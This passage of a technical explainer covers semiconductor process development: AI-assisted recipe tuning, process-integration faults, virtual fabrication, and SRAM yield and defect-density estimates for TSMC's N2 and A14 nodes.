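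This task had two settings, compared with 11 for Lam's etch. Yanguas-Gil sees no significant advantage in using the agent over simpler algorithms for a process known to be self-limiting. Unlike those algorithms, though, the agent can use hints that engineers give in plain language. In one test, a hint about the first gas's pressure cut the average number of experiments from 21 to 13.

### Training on a simulator first

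An algorithm can also gain prior knowledge by training on a simulated machine. In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to simulate an etching machine and a second to propose a recipe for a given target. They trained the second network against the first before using it on the real machine, where it needed only five rounds to meet its targets.

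The machine in these experiments was also a model. Updating the network requires knowing how each result would change with each setting, which can be calculated directly from a model. On a real machine with 11 settings, measuring this by changing one setting at a time would take 12 etches per round, or 60 for the five rounds. A team could calculate it from the imitation instead, as long as the imitation was accurate.

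The practice also costs money. Gottscho estimates that programming one type of etch into Lam's simulator costs $100,000 in labour, and that training a fast imitation of the simulator on 240,533 simulated etches costs another $30,000. The total is more than the expert spent on the whole game, so the expense makes sense only if engineers can reuse the simulator for many similar recipes.

Faster simulators can save less time than their speeds suggest. The network in *EPreNet* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) predicts an image of an etched profile in 39 milliseconds, while the physics simulation it imitates takes about 1,300 seconds. But the network needs images of the first half of the etch to predict the second half, so engineers would still have to simulate the first half for a new recipe and would save only about half the simulation time. The network's average depth error was 32 nanometres,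 nearly the height of a fin in Intel's 22-nanometre process.

Some recipes can be tuned without wafers. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes a language-model agent that improves the recipes software uses to correct a mask's shapes for blurring. A commercial program scored each attempt, and the agent achieved a smaller worst-case error than seven other methods on both layers tested. An agent can try many more ideas this way than it could on an etching machine, but the fab still has to check the final masks on wafers.

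### Tests on real machines

Researchers have used Bayesian optimisation on real films for several years, starting with small problems. *Bayesian Machine Learning for Efficient Minimization of Defects in ALD Passivation Layers* describes a search over only 125 combinations of settings.

In a much harder test on production wafers, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) tuned a laser that cuts finished wafers into separate chips (*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*). They had to adjust 11 settings, as in Lam's game, to balance cutting speed against chip strength while avoiding cracks. The algorithm generated three recipes at a time. It relied on quick optical measurements until it found a promising region of settings, and only then used strength tests, which broke at least ten chips per recipe.

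The search took about three weeks and four wafers, whereas an engineer typically needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers. The algorithm saved expert labour, because a technician could run it, but it did not save time or material. The best recipe from the algorithm alone cut 3.25 wafers an hour, compared with 3.01 for an engineer's recipe. After an engineer refined the algorithm's recipe, it cut 4.03. When Leeftink and colleagues tested another recipe, which the model had predicted would be fast and acceptable, it cracked the corners of 16% of the chips.

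Dicing happens after the fab finishes the wafer, so it doesn't hold up a new node. The closest recent example of a language model running a deposition machine comes from X-ray optics. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote recipes for a machine that sputters alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. Each pair of layers had to be 6.85 nanometres thick, to within 3%. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for all the mirrors the team measured.

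The agent calculated its first recipe from the laboratory's records, and two mirrors made with it came out about 20% too thick. Carbon was arriving 30% faster than the records said. The agent then fitted a simple rule to the measurements, with

thickness = r × (t − 6.07 s)

where r is the deposition rate and t is the time the shutter stays open. For carbon it used a rate of 0.05516 nanometres per second and shortened the time from 133 to 104 seconds. The next mirror was off by 2.26%, and after a second correction the error fell to 0.79%.

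This correction was easy, since scaling the carbon time in proportion to the measured thickness would have given 103 seconds. More impressively, the agent wrote working recipes in the machine's own language and restarted the machine after repeated faults without help. It also made mistakes, such as leaving the bottom layer's deposition time unchanged after measurements showed the layer was a third too thin. In one run the machine went through the entire recipe with no sample in the holder, which the agent had no way to detect. Penkov and colleagues never deposited the human-written recipe they had planned as a comparison, so their experiment can't show whether the agent was faster than a person.

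People can also do well with simple methods when the settings mostly act independently. In the gallium oxide experiment by Wakabayashi and colleagues, a person who tuned the four settings one at a time had, after 58 runs, nearly matched the algorithm's best film. Algorithms should have a larger advantage in an etch like Lam's, where changing one setting to fix the depth can spoil the width.

### When a faster module shortens the node

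Finishing a module sooner brings the node forward only if the next full-flow lot is waiting for that module. The lot can start before the module's recipe is ready, as long as the recipe is ready by the time the wafers reach that step. If the recipe will be ready on day r and the wafers take d days to reach the step, the lot can start no earlier than day r − d. The lot's earliest start date is the latest of these dates across all modules.

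This example uses invented dates for three modules.

| Module | Recipe ready | Wafers reach the step after | Lot can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | day 70 | 20 days | day 50 |
| Contacts | day 80 | 40 days | day 40 |
| First metal level | day 84 | 50 days | day 34 |

The metal level takes the longest to develop, but the lot cannot start until the gate is ready. Halving the development time for the metal level would therefore not make the lot start any earlier. Halving it for the gate would save 35 days of work on that module, but the lot would start only 10 days earlier because it would then have to wait for the contacts.

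Speeding up every module works better. If all three teams saved 28% of their time, the low end of the range calculated from Lam's game, the lot could start on day 30 instead of day 50. With a saving of 44%, it could start on day 19. But if the engineers also needed results from the previous full-flow lot, and those arrived on day 45, the new lot could not start before then in either case.

Starting a wafer lot before all its recipes are ready is risky. If the contact recipe is late, the wafers have to wait at the etching machine. A recipe that worked on short-loop wafers may also fail on wafers that have been through the earlier steps. A team that finishes early can reduce that risk by using its spare time to widen the process window.

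## Integration: making the whole process flow work

A recipe that meets its specification on short-loop wafers can still fail in the complete flow, because hundreds of earlier steps have shaped the surface it works on and hundreds of later steps will alter its result. Integration engineers have to find these failures and decide which module should change. Rapidus's difficulty with memory cells, reported by Shilov, appears to be such a problem.

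### Why good modules fail together

Heat from later steps can undo earlier work. Dopants, the added atoms that make silicon n-type or p-type, spread a little further each time the wafer gets hot. If one team adds a hotter anneal (a heat treatment), the heat also moves the dopants that another team placed weeks before. In a nanosheet flow, heat makes the silicon-germanium layers mix with the silicon between them, so the etch that should remove only the silicon-germanium also removes some of the silicon.

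Misalignment accumulates because the scanner aligns each layer to only one earlier layer. Suppose the fab aligns the gates to the fins with a typical error of 1 nanometre, and the contacts to the gates with the same error. The squares of independent errors add, so the typical error between contacts and fins is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 nanometres. After four such alignments in a chain, the typical error between the first and last layers is 2 nanometres.

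Every film also pulls or pushes on the material around it, and this stress changes whenever a step adds or removes material. Thin structures can lean, and the wafer can bend enough to misalign the next layer. According to Chakarov (2025), non-destructive stress measurements either have low resolution or need large EUV or X-ray sources, so engineers often calculate the stress instead.

Other failures come from material in the wrong place. Common ones in gate-all-around transistors include leftover silicon-germanium, residue from the temporary gate, and source and drain crystals that grow until they touch their neighbours (*Accelerating GAA Logic Yield Optimization With Digital Twins*, a Semiconductor Engineering article about work at Lam).

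Small errors in shape can also pass from layer to layer. In spacer patterning, a temporary line that is slightly too wide makes the gaps between fins alternate between wide and narrow. The next etch cuts to different depths in the two gaps, so neighbouring fins have different heights and carry different currents.

### A fault at IBM, from mask edge to gate resistance

*22nm Technology Yield Optimization Using Multivariate 3D Virtual Fabrication* (Cipriany, Jagannathan and colleagues, 2013) describes a fault in IBM's 22-nanometre process that no single module team could have fixed. It involved the silicon nitride cap on top of the gate. The cap had to protect the gate while the fab grew crystals for the sources and drains. An etch then removed the cap so that metal could react with the gate's silicon to form silicide, a thin layer with low resistance. A cap that was too thin would not protect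 the gate, and the etch would leave some of the cap behind if it was too thick.

The problem occurred where a gate crossed from an n-type transistor to a p-type one. The fab covers one region while it works on the other, so the edges of several masks meet at that border. When the scanner slightly misplaced those edges, the earlier etches left the cap too thick there. The final etch then left a patch of nitride that kept the metal away from the silicon. No silicide formed under the patch, which made the gate's resistance too high.

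Failures began at about two standard deviations of total placement error. If four mask edges are each off by one standard deviation, the total is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, so every lithography step can be well within its own limits and the gate can still fail. The fault was easy to miss because test structures with all the edges in their intended places had excellent yield. A longer final etch would remove the leftover nitride but could damage the gate wherever the cap was thin.

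### The baseline and the experiments on it

Integration engineers work from a baseline, the current agreed version of the entire flow, which Intel calls the plan of record. They run baseline lots regularly to learn how much the results vary when nobody has changed the flow. When they split a lot of wafers, they usually leave one group on the baseline for comparison.

*Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment* (Rastogi, 1999) describes how Intel organised experiments at a Santa Clara fab that ran development and production on the same machines. Engineers wrote a split table listing which wafers would get which treatment. Because the fab limited the number of experimental wafers, an integration group decided which experiments would run and how many wafers each would get. The group then arranged any special recipes and masks and took the plan to an Experiment Review Committee.

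Setting up an experiment took two days to a week and processing the wafers took about eight weeks, so eliminating the set-up time would have sped up the cycle by only 4 to 13%. Most set-up tasks took minutes or hours, but the paperwork waited in queues and for signatures, and engineers had to repeat the procedure whenever they changed an experiment. The checks were useful because an experiment with unusual readings could cause the monitoring system to shut down a production machine.

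### From a bad reading to a picture of the fault

Engineers measure film thickness, line width and alignment on some wafers as they move through the fab. These measurements can reveal a bad step within hours, but they cannot show whether the finished structure conducts. To check that, engineers build electrical test structures beside the transistors and probe them. They can probe some of these after the first metal level, weeks before the wafer is complete.

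Each structure is designed to expose a particular fault. For the nitride problem, IBM used a long, narrow gate that snaked back and forth across the border between n-type and p-type regions, so that many small patches of missing silicide added up to a measurable rise in resistance. To find broken contacts, engineers connect many in a row. If each contact has a probability p of failing, a chain of N contacts conducts with a probability of

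(1 − p)^N

If one contact in a million fails, a chain of 100,000 contacts works 90% of the time, and a chain of a million works only 37% of the time. By testing chains of several lengths, engineers can estimate a failure rate too low to measure one contact at a time.

Electrical test is relatively quick. A tester that measures 20 places on each wafer, at two minutes per place, takes about 17 hours to test a lot of 25 wafers. The results show which structure failed and where on the wafer, but often not why.

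To find out why the chain is broken, an analyst first has to locate the break. One method is to scan the chain with an electron beam, which makes the part still connected to ground look different from the part beyond the break. The analyst then cuts out a thin slice with an ion beam and photographs it in an electron microscope. The images and measurements take between half a day and six days, going by Gottscho's estimate for etched profiles, and the laboratory's queue can extend that to the one to two weeks Hutcheson gives. Cutting the slice destroys that part of the wafer, so a wrong guess about the location can destroy the evidence.

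### Seven questions for one lot

Suppose three teams each want to change the baseline. One wants to grow the source and drain crystals for longer to lower their resistance, another wants a hotter anneal, and the third wants a longer contact etch. With an old and a new setting for each change, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Running three wafers per combination uses 24 of the 25 in a lot, and engineers can remove the last one partway through for cross-sections.

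Engineers can answer seven questions by comparing the eight groups: what effect each of the three changes has, whether each of the three pairs interacts, and whether all three together have an effect that the pairs don't explain. Every comparison uses all 24 wafers, with 12 on each side. Testing one change at a time against a shared baseline group would require four groups of 12, or 48 wafers, for the same precision, and would not show whether the changes interact.

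These invented results give the share of test transistors that meet their targets, averaged over the two contact etches:

| | Old anneal | Hotter anneal |
|---|---|---|
| Old growth time | 70% | 80% |
| Longer growth time | 82% | 40% |

The larger crystals and the hotter anneal each help when introduced alone. If their gains added up, making both changes would bring the share to 92%, but the share falls to 40%. A likely reason is that the larger crystals put dopant closer to the channel and the hotter anneal drives it in, so the transistors leak. Two teams working separately would each have recommended their own change, and the fault would have appeared only after the baseline included both.

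The next question is whether a milder anneal would work with the longer growth time. Engineers could have included more temperatures in the first lot, but they can't test everything at once. Five changes with two settings each make 32 combinations, more than the lot has wafers. A well-chosen 16 of them will still show the effect of each change and each pair of changes, as long as combinations of three or more have no effects of their own. The team has to decide which of the remaining questions to test first.

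Engineers can't answer some questions sooner by running more wafers. If the transistors in a lot leak badly, engineers can't use that lot to find out how fast a circuit made from them would run. Changing the pattern usually requires a new mask, although engineers can place several versions side by side on one mask. IBM did this for its nitride fault, drawing test structures with their edges shifted by different amounts.

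Counting wafers can also mislead. The handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, describes measurement sites as nested within wafers and wafers within runs. If a furnace anneals 12 wafers together at the old temperature and 12 at the new one, the experiment compares only two furnace runs. Any difference in the results could come from the temperature or from something else that differed between the runs. Engineers need more runs, and often another lot, to tell which.

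### Admitting a change to the baseline

Before a change enters the baseline, a board with members from the affected modules reviews the evidence. It asks whether the improvement repeats, whether it harms anything else, and whether the fab can hold the new settings. Approval affects everyone, because later experiments will use the changed flow as their baseline.

Random defects can hide the benefit of a process change, because a few particles can lower the yield of the wafers that received the better treatment. Patterson (2003), in *Use of a by-wafer yield model for improved signal to noise*, proposed reserving part of each wafer for structures that measure random defects, then using those measurements to correct the comparison. Suppose the baseline wafers yield 63% and the changed wafers 60%, but the test structures show that random defects alone would have limited them to 90% and 75% respectively.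 Dividing each yield by its limit gives 63/90 = 70% for the baseline and 60/75 = 80% for the change, so the board should prefer the change despite its lower raw yield.

Changes become harder to make as the node approaches production. Under Intel's "copy exactly" policy, as Rastogi describes it, once the development fab had handed over a process, every fab using it had to approve any change. This kept the fabs consistent but slowed improvement, so a development team had good reason to resolve interactions between process steps before the handover.

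### Building the flow in software

Virtual fabrication software builds a three-dimensional model of a small piece of the chip by applying the process steps in order. It uses simple rules for each step instead of simulating the plasma or the chemistry. A deposition step might add 5 nanometres of material to every exposed surface, and an etch might remove one material ten times as fast downwards as sideways. This makes it practical to model the whole flow over an area containing many transistors, for which detailed physical simulations are usually too slow.

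One widely used program, SEMulator3D, divides space into voxels, small cubes that each record what material they contain. Clark (2014) recommends at least two voxels across the smallest feature, so a 5-nanometre film needs voxels no larger than 2.5 nanometres. Halving the voxel size multiplies the number of voxels by eight. Most voxels have neighbours of the same material, so the program can compress the data, often by a factor of 10,000.

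The rules are only useful if they match the fab, so engineers adjust them until the model's thicknesses and shapes agree with measurements and electron microscope cross-sections of real wafers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Process Model Precision* describes a program that ranks the settings by importance and then fits them to these cross-sections. A new kind of structure therefore still needs some real wafers before the model can reduce the need for more.

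Cipriany and colleagues, some of whom worked for the maker of SEMulator3D, used the software to study the nitride fault. After calibrating the model, they shifted the mask edges in many combinations and measured the remaining nitride in each virtual structure. The model predicted that failures would begin near two standard deviations of total error. Measurements of real test structures matched this prediction, and the structures' current fell as the predicted amount of leftover nitride rose.

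The team then modelled many alternative positions for the mask edges, checking the effects on logic transistors and memory as well. IBM had originally tried to keep the nitride flat, but, counterintuitively, the best design left it uneven even when every edge was perfectly placed. The model predicted that this design would tolerate nearly four standard deviations of error. IBM changed several masks and modules at once and rebuilt the same test structures, which tolerated five standard deviations.

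For a single normally distributed error, about 1 case in 22 lies beyond two standard deviations, 1 in 16,000 beyond four, and 1 in 1.7 million beyond five. The combined error of several masks follows a more complicated distribution, but the improvement was clearly large. Engineers checked both the old and the new design on silicon, so the result is strong evidence that the model could find a good solution. The evidence that it saved time is weaker. IBM made one redesign instead of searching through many mask designs, but Cipriany and colleagues don't estimate how many lots the search would have needed.

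Lam, which now owns the software, has since applied it to a complete gate-all-around flow. Engineers randomly varied the process settings around a baseline, counted more than ten types of failure, and used machine learning to find better targets for the measurements made during the flow. According to Semiconductor Engineering, shorts between sources or drains and the metal gate fell from about 80% to nearly zero, and those between neighbouring n-type and p-type crystals from about 69% to 4%. The share of virtual trials with no failure rose from 1.6% to 87.2%.

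These figures show how much easier it is to fix interactions together than one at a time. If the two types of short were independent, only 6% of trials would have avoided both (0.20 × 0.31), and fixing only one type would still have left most trials failing. The 87.2% pass rate is not a forecast of chip yield, because it covers small simulated structures and a real chip has billions of transistors. According to the article, engineers calibrated the model with measurements from real wafers, but the article reports no wafers made with the new targets.

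Silicon Semiconductor's *Fabtex Yield Optimizer improves processes for high-volume Manufacturing* reports that Lam's commercial version, Fabtex, helped an unnamed chipmaker fix a defect caused by steps spread from the start of the flow to the contacts. The software identified the steps responsible and recommended a correction, which worked on real wafers without creating other systematic defects. In another case, a chipmaker corrected a new product's defects in the model before running it on wafers, which the article says saved months. Both accounts come from the vendor's side, and neither gives the number of lots avoided.

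### AI that looks for causes

Other AI systems start with a real failure and look for its cause. *SemiFA* (2026) describes one that takes an image of a defect, retrieves the five most similar past cases, and collects recent alarms and sensor readings from the machine involved. A model that handles images and text then ranks possible causes. For example, it might link a ring of defects to a drift in an etching machine's radio-frequency power.

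*Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes a system for an earlier part of the job, finding information. A language model identifies which databases could hold the answer to an engineer's question, searches them and writes a reply. Its developers say the system ran reliably in a working environment, but it is meant to save engineers time at their desks.

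Companies report faster diagnosis in production too. The head of a Korean start-up says its software finds the cause of defects in hours (이, 2026, *반도체 제조 공정에 AI 적용… 불량 원인 몇 시간이면 찾죠*). At Intel, AI agents that monitor important equipment reportedly detected anomalies 30% faster and saved about $7.5 million a year in one case (이, 2026, *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감*).

Development lots are a harder problem because they provide less data. In Semiconductor Engineering's *When And Where To Implement AI/ML In Fabs*, Anjaneya Thakar of Synopsys says that a yield model built from one lot of 25 wafers would improve vastly with data from 5,000, and again with 500,000. A production fab can collect that many, but a development team may have only a few lots made with the current baseline. Past cases are also less helpful when the transistor is new. In the article's best example, from the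 software company PDF Solutions, algorithms searched data from thousands of sensors and traced a production problem to one etching machine with an incorrectly fitted sealing ring. An integration fault like IBM's can't be traced this way, because every machine may be working as intended.

There is less evidence on AI that chooses the next experiment. The agent in *VPEvolve* comes close, since it keeps a record of which changes helped, including counterexamples, and uses it to choose the next of ten trials. Those trials run in software, however, not on wafers. None of these 2025 and 2026 works reports an agent designing the splits for a full-flow lot or measures a reduction in the number of such lots. In *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* (October 2026), Lam Research promised "less wafer experimentation" for memory chips. That would be more valuable than the gains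 measured so far, which are hours saved in analysis and monitoring.

Over six successive cycles like the 111-day example, instant analysis would save 84 days in total, while avoiding one cycle would save 111.

Better diagnosis could avoid a cycle by making the first fix more likely to work. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, a team needs two lots on average, and at 80% it needs 1.25. But engineers can already test several fixes in one split lot. If their three best guesses have chances of 50%, 20% and 10% of being the true cause, a lot that tests all three has an 80% chance of including the right fix. An AI system would therefore save the most lots on faults whose cause isn't among the engineers' first few guesses.

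## SRAM yield and defect density as tests of readiness

When integration engineers first have a stable baseline, most customers' chips don't exist yet, so yield engineers judge the process by a test vehicle. This is usually built around a large array of SRAM (static random-access memory), the fast memory that processors use for their caches. TSMC announces the yield of these arrays years before a node reaches production, so outsiders can follow its progress.

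### The six-transistor cell

An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input, and each inverter's output feeds the other's input. If one side of this loop is high, the other has to be low, so the loop holds its state as long as it has power. The other two transistors, the access transistors, connect the two sides to a pair of wires called bit lines. A word line runs along each row of cells and switches on their access transistors.

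To read a cell, the memory charges both bit lines and turns on the word line. The side that stores a 0 drains its bit line slightly, and an amplifier detects which line's voltage has fallen. To write, the memory grounds one bit line, which pulls that side of the cell low and flips the loop.

Reading and writing put opposite demands on the access transistors. During a read, charge flows from the bit line into the side that holds the 0. The inverter's n-type transistor must drain it quickly enough, or the cell flips and loses its data. During a write, the access transistor must overpower the inverter's p-type transistor. The access transistor therefore has to be weaker than the n-type transistor and stronger than the p-type one, in a cell that designers have made as small as they can.

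### What an array reveals

According to TSMC, N2's high-density SRAM cell covers 0.021 square micrometres, the area of a square about 0.14 micrometres on each side. A 256-megabit (Mb) array has 268 million of these cells, with 1.6 billion transistors in total. The wires and contacts are so close together that a particle too small to matter elsewhere on a chip can connect two of them.

Because every cell has the same layout, engineers can rule out the design as the cause when one cell fails and its neighbours work. A tester writes a pattern into the array, reads it back and records the address of every wrong bit. A whole row of failures suggests a broken word line, a whole column suggests a broken bit line, and two adjacent failures suggest a bad contact that both cells share. The address locates the fault to within a fraction of a micrometre, so an analyst doesn't have to search for it before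 cutting a sample, as they would with a broken chain of contacts.

An array also exposes small random differences between transistors. Two transistors with the same layout still turn on at slightly different gate voltages, partly because they contain slightly different numbers and arrangements of atoms. Most cells tolerate this mismatch, but a few get an unlucky combination. For 90% of 256 Mb arrays to have no failing cell, the chance p that any one cell fails must satisfy

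(1 − p)^268,000,000 = 0.9

which gives a p of about 4 in 10 billion. If the cells' safety margins follow a normal distribution, the average margin has to be more than six standard deviations. Engineers could measure thousands of single transistors without ever finding such a rare failure.

Making transistors that work individually is much easier than making a large memory from them, as Rapidus's reported trouble with its memory cells suggests.

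### Minimum operating voltage

A cell's safety margin shrinks as its supply voltage falls. An array's minimum operating voltage, or Vmin, is the lowest voltage at which every cell still reads and writes correctly. Designers want a low Vmin because switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage.

In this invented example, the average margin is 180 millivolts at a supply of 0.70 volts and falls by 0.6 millivolts for each millivolt the supply is lowered. The standard deviation is 25 millivolts at every supply voltage.

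| Supply voltage | Average margin, in standard deviations | Expected failing cells per 256 Mb array | Arrays with no failing cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 V | 7.2 | 0.00008 | 99.99% |
| 0.650 V | 6.0 | 0.26 | 77% |
| 0.625 V | 5.4 | 8.9 | 0.01% |

Lowering the test voltage by 75 millivolts reduces the yield from almost 100% to almost zero, even with no new particles on the wafer. A yield figure is therefore hard to interpret without the test voltage, and Wei did not give one when he announced A14's SRAM yield.

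Circuit designers can also lower Vmin without any change to the process. One method, write assist, pulls the bit line below ground to help flip a cell that is hard to write. A 2-nanometre TSMC memory presented at the VLSI Symposium (2026), a chip conference, adjusts this pull to the position of the row, because cells at the far end of a bit line need a strong pull that would waste power on nearby cells. The memory also uses two supply voltages, so the engineers tested it across combinations of the two.

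Vmin is also useful to check when engineers make transistors faster, because a change that helps logic can upset the balance inside the memory cell. Intel reports that 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, delivers 9% more performance at the same power and matches the original's SRAM Vmin (VLSI Symposium, *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet*, 2026).

### Spare rows and product-like vehicles

Memory designers usually include redundancy in the form of a few spare rows and columns. After the test, the chip stores the addresses of the faulty rows and columns, often in fuses, and sends requests for them to the spares. Repair can fix an array with a few bad cells or one broken line, but not one with a short circuit in its power supply. Yield engineers want the yield before repair because they can learn more about the process from it, while product managers care about the yield after repair.

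A plain SRAM array does not test most of a product's circuits, so chipmakers also build "product-like" test vehicles that combine memory with the kinds of logic customers use. TSMC's 2024 N2 paper, listed on the company's *Logic* research page, describes a logic test chip with more than three billion gates, including processor and graphics blocks. Wei said A14's latest results came from an internal "product-like vehicle" but did not describe its contents.

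### From yield to defect density

Defect density lets engineers compare test chips of different sizes. Suppose a chip has area A and the wafer has an average of D0 fatal defects per unit of area, scattered at random. Divide the chip into n tiny squares, each with a chance A × D0 / n of containing a defect. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − A × D0 / n)^n, which approaches the Poisson yield formula as n grows:

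Y = exp(−A × D0)

To find D0 from a measured yield, engineers turn the formula round, so that D0 = −ln(Y) / A.

Defects often come in clusters. A scratch or a burst of particles can ruin several neighbouring chips, and the edge of a wafer often has more defects than the centre. Suppose the average is one defect per chip, but half the chips are in a region that averages 1.8 and half are in one that averages 0.2. The yield is then (e^−1.8 + e^−0.2) / 2 = 49%, compared with 37% if both regions averaged one. Clustering raises the yield because more of the defects land on chips that have already failed.

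The negative binomial formula allows for this:

Y = (1 + A × D0 / α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering, and as α grows the formula turns back into the Poisson one.

Applying either formula to N2 requires the area of the array. TSMC's published density for N2 is 38.1 Mb per square millimetre, so 256 Mb would fill 6.7 square millimetres. That density accounts for the area of some of the circuits that operate the cells. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, describes a block of 4,096 by 145 cells, which at the published density take up about 84% of its area. TSMC saved space by attaching more cells to each bit line, so that fewer supporting circuits serve the same amount of memory. At 7 nanometres, SemiWiki's figures of 25 Mb per square millimetre and 0.027 square micrometres per cell imply that cells filled only about 70% of an array.

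The table converts three SRAM yields into defect densities, then applies them to a chip of 100 square millimetres with no repair. The columns for clustered defects use an α of 2.

| SRAM yield | D0 per cm², Poisson | Yield of 100 mm² chip, Poisson | D0 per cm², clustered | Yield of 100 mm² chip, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.3 | 0.003% | 12.3 | 2% |
| 80% | 3.3 | 4% | 3.5 | 13% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 21% | 1.6 | 31% |

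A 90% yield on the SRAM array implies a yield of only about 21% on the 100-square-millimetre chip, because the chip has about 15 times the array's area and 0.9 to the 15th power is about 0.21. Raising the array's yield from 80% to 90% halves the defect density.

### How far off the conversion could be

The true defect density could be much higher if TSMC's 90% is the yield after repair. Suppose the spares can fix any one defect in an array but not two. If arrays have an average of λ defects, the yield is the chance of zero or one defect, e^(−λ) × (1 + λ). A 90% yield then gives a λ of 0.53 and a D0 of 7.9 per square centimetre, five times the figure calculated without repair. With more spares, the density would be higher still. A 256 Mb array needs about 450 blocks like the one Lapedus describes, and each could have its own spares. TSMC's announcements don't specify whether the yields are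 before or after repair.

Other corrections would lower the estimated defect density instead. The N2 paper mentions both high-density cells and larger high-current cells. If the array covered 8 square millimetres instead of 6.7, a 90% yield would mean 1.3 defects per square centimetre.

Logic is also less dense than memory, so some particles that would ruin a memory array do no harm in logic. Defects in a product's memory can also be repaired. If half of the 100-square-millimetre chip were memory in which every defect could be fixed, the yield would rise from 21% to 46%. If the logic were also only half as sensitive to defects, the yield would reach 68%. The conversion is useful for tracking how fast a process is improving, provided the test stays the same, but it is a poor forecast of any product's yield.

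### What TSMC disclosed for N2 and A14

For a node in development, TSMC reports transistor performance as a percentage of the target and the percentage yield of a 256 Mb SRAM. McLellan (2023), in *TSMC Technology Roadmap, 2023 Version*, recorded the first pair of figures for N2 at the company's April symposium. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* gives the 2024 pair and the April 2026 figures for A14. Wei gave the July figures on TSMC's earnings call. The 2025 entry comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year*.

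The last column counts to the fourth quarter of 2025 for N2 and to any month of 2028 for A14.

| Date | Node | Transistor performance, share of target | 256 Mb SRAM yield | Months before volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | N2 | Over 80% | Over 50% | 30–32 |
| April 2024 | N2 | Over 90% | Over 80% | 18–20 |
| December 2024 | N2 | Not given | About 90% or more | 10–12 |
| April 2025 | N2 | Close to target | Over 90% on average | 6–8 |
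| April 2026 | A14 | Over 85% | Over 80% | 21–32 |
| July 2026 | A14 | Close to 90% | Close to 90% | 18–29 |

The early N2 yields probably came from the better lots. AnandTech reported in 2024 that the average was about 35% in April 2023 and 70% in March 2024, and that the figure of over 80% depended on the batch. By the Poisson formula, an average of 70% means 5.3 defects per square centimetre, compared with 3.3 for 80%. TSMC hasn't said whether the A14 figures are averages. If they are, A14 is further ahead of N2 than the table shows.

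If the figures are taken at face value, A14 reached 80% between 1 and 14 months earlier than N2 did, relative to volume production. The range is wide because TSMC has given only a year for A14's volume production. Tom's Hardware expects it in the second half of 2028, which would narrow the lead to 7 to 14 months.

A14 also improved faster, going from just over 80% to nearly 90% in three months, while N2 took up to eight. A 2-nanometre lot typically spends 120 days in the fab, so the wafers behind the July figure were probably already being processed when TSMC announced the April figure, unless it rushed the lots through or tested the arrays before the wafers were complete.

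Tom's Hardware attributes some of the speed to experience, since N2 was TSMC's first node with nanosheets and A14 is its second generation. This is reasonable because TSMC could start A14 with recipes and failure records from N2. The arrays may also differ in size. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* relays a reported target of less than 0.017 square micrometres for A14's memory cell. If the array shrank in proportion to the cell, it would cover 5.4 square millimetres, and a 90% yield would mean 1.9 defects per square centimetre instead of 1.6. This would cancel some, but not most, of A14's advantage.

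The performance figures are harder to interpret. A14 is supposed to be 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power. If "close to 90%" means 90% of the target speed, A14's transistors were about as fast as N2's in July 2026 (0.9 × 1.10 = 0.99 and 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.04). McLellan took the 80% figure for N2 to mean that TSMC considered the work on N2's logic transistors 80% done, which would be a less precise measure. On either reading, TSMC had more work left on A14's speed than the SRAM yield suggests.

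### Why A14 is still due in 2028

In April 2025, TSMC (2025) planned to start A14 production in 2028 and described yield as ahead of schedule. The news over the next 18 months was good, but the planned date was still 2028 in October 2026. Tom's Hardware suggested that the progress might allow an earlier start if customers' designs were ready.

Customers' product designs weren't close to ready in 2026. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the design kit reached version 0.9 only in November. Wei said in July that customer tape-outs were running ahead of schedule, but any that came before version 0.9 had to use an earlier kit and were probably test chips. A customer starting a full product with the November kit has at most about two years to design it, have masks made and test the first wafers for production to begin by the end of 2028.

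Building the fab also takes time. *TSMC's 1.4nm Process Is Seeing Zero Progression Roadblocks* (Sohail, 2026) reports that TSMC's first A14 plant was nearing completion in July 2026, with pilot production possible from the third quarter of 2027. If volume production follows about a year later, as it did for N2, it will begin in the third quarter of 2028. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC had begun preparing A14 capacity and would more than double the N2 family's annual capacity in 2027. A14 therefore has to compete with N2 for new machines and the people who install them.

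Faster yield learning has given process development some slack, but design and construction still set the production date. TSMC hasn't confirmed this explanation, but it fits the order of events better than a hidden problem with the process. TSMC can use the slack to raise performance or to start production with a better yield, which would save wafers even if production started no sooner.

TSMC may also have changed the date without announcing it. It could move A14 from December 2028 to January 2028 without contradicting its public plan. Design & Reuse cites a report, originally from DigiTimes, that mass production was due in the first half of 2028. If that report is right, and TSMC once planned for the second half, as Tom's Hardware expected, then A14 is now due some months earlier.

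### Intel's test chips and the wait for products

Intel used to announce its first large working SRAM on each new process. The table compares those announcements with the launch of the first major processors.

| Process | Working SRAM announced | Capacity | First major processors | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | March 2002 | 52 Mb | February 2004 | 23 months |
| 65 nm | August 2004 | 70 Mb | January 2006 | 17 months |
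| 45 nm | January 2006 | 153 Mb | November 2007 | 22 months |
| 32 nm | September 2007 | 291 Mb | January 2010 | 28 months |
| 22 nm | September 2009 | 364 Mb | April 2012 | 31 months |

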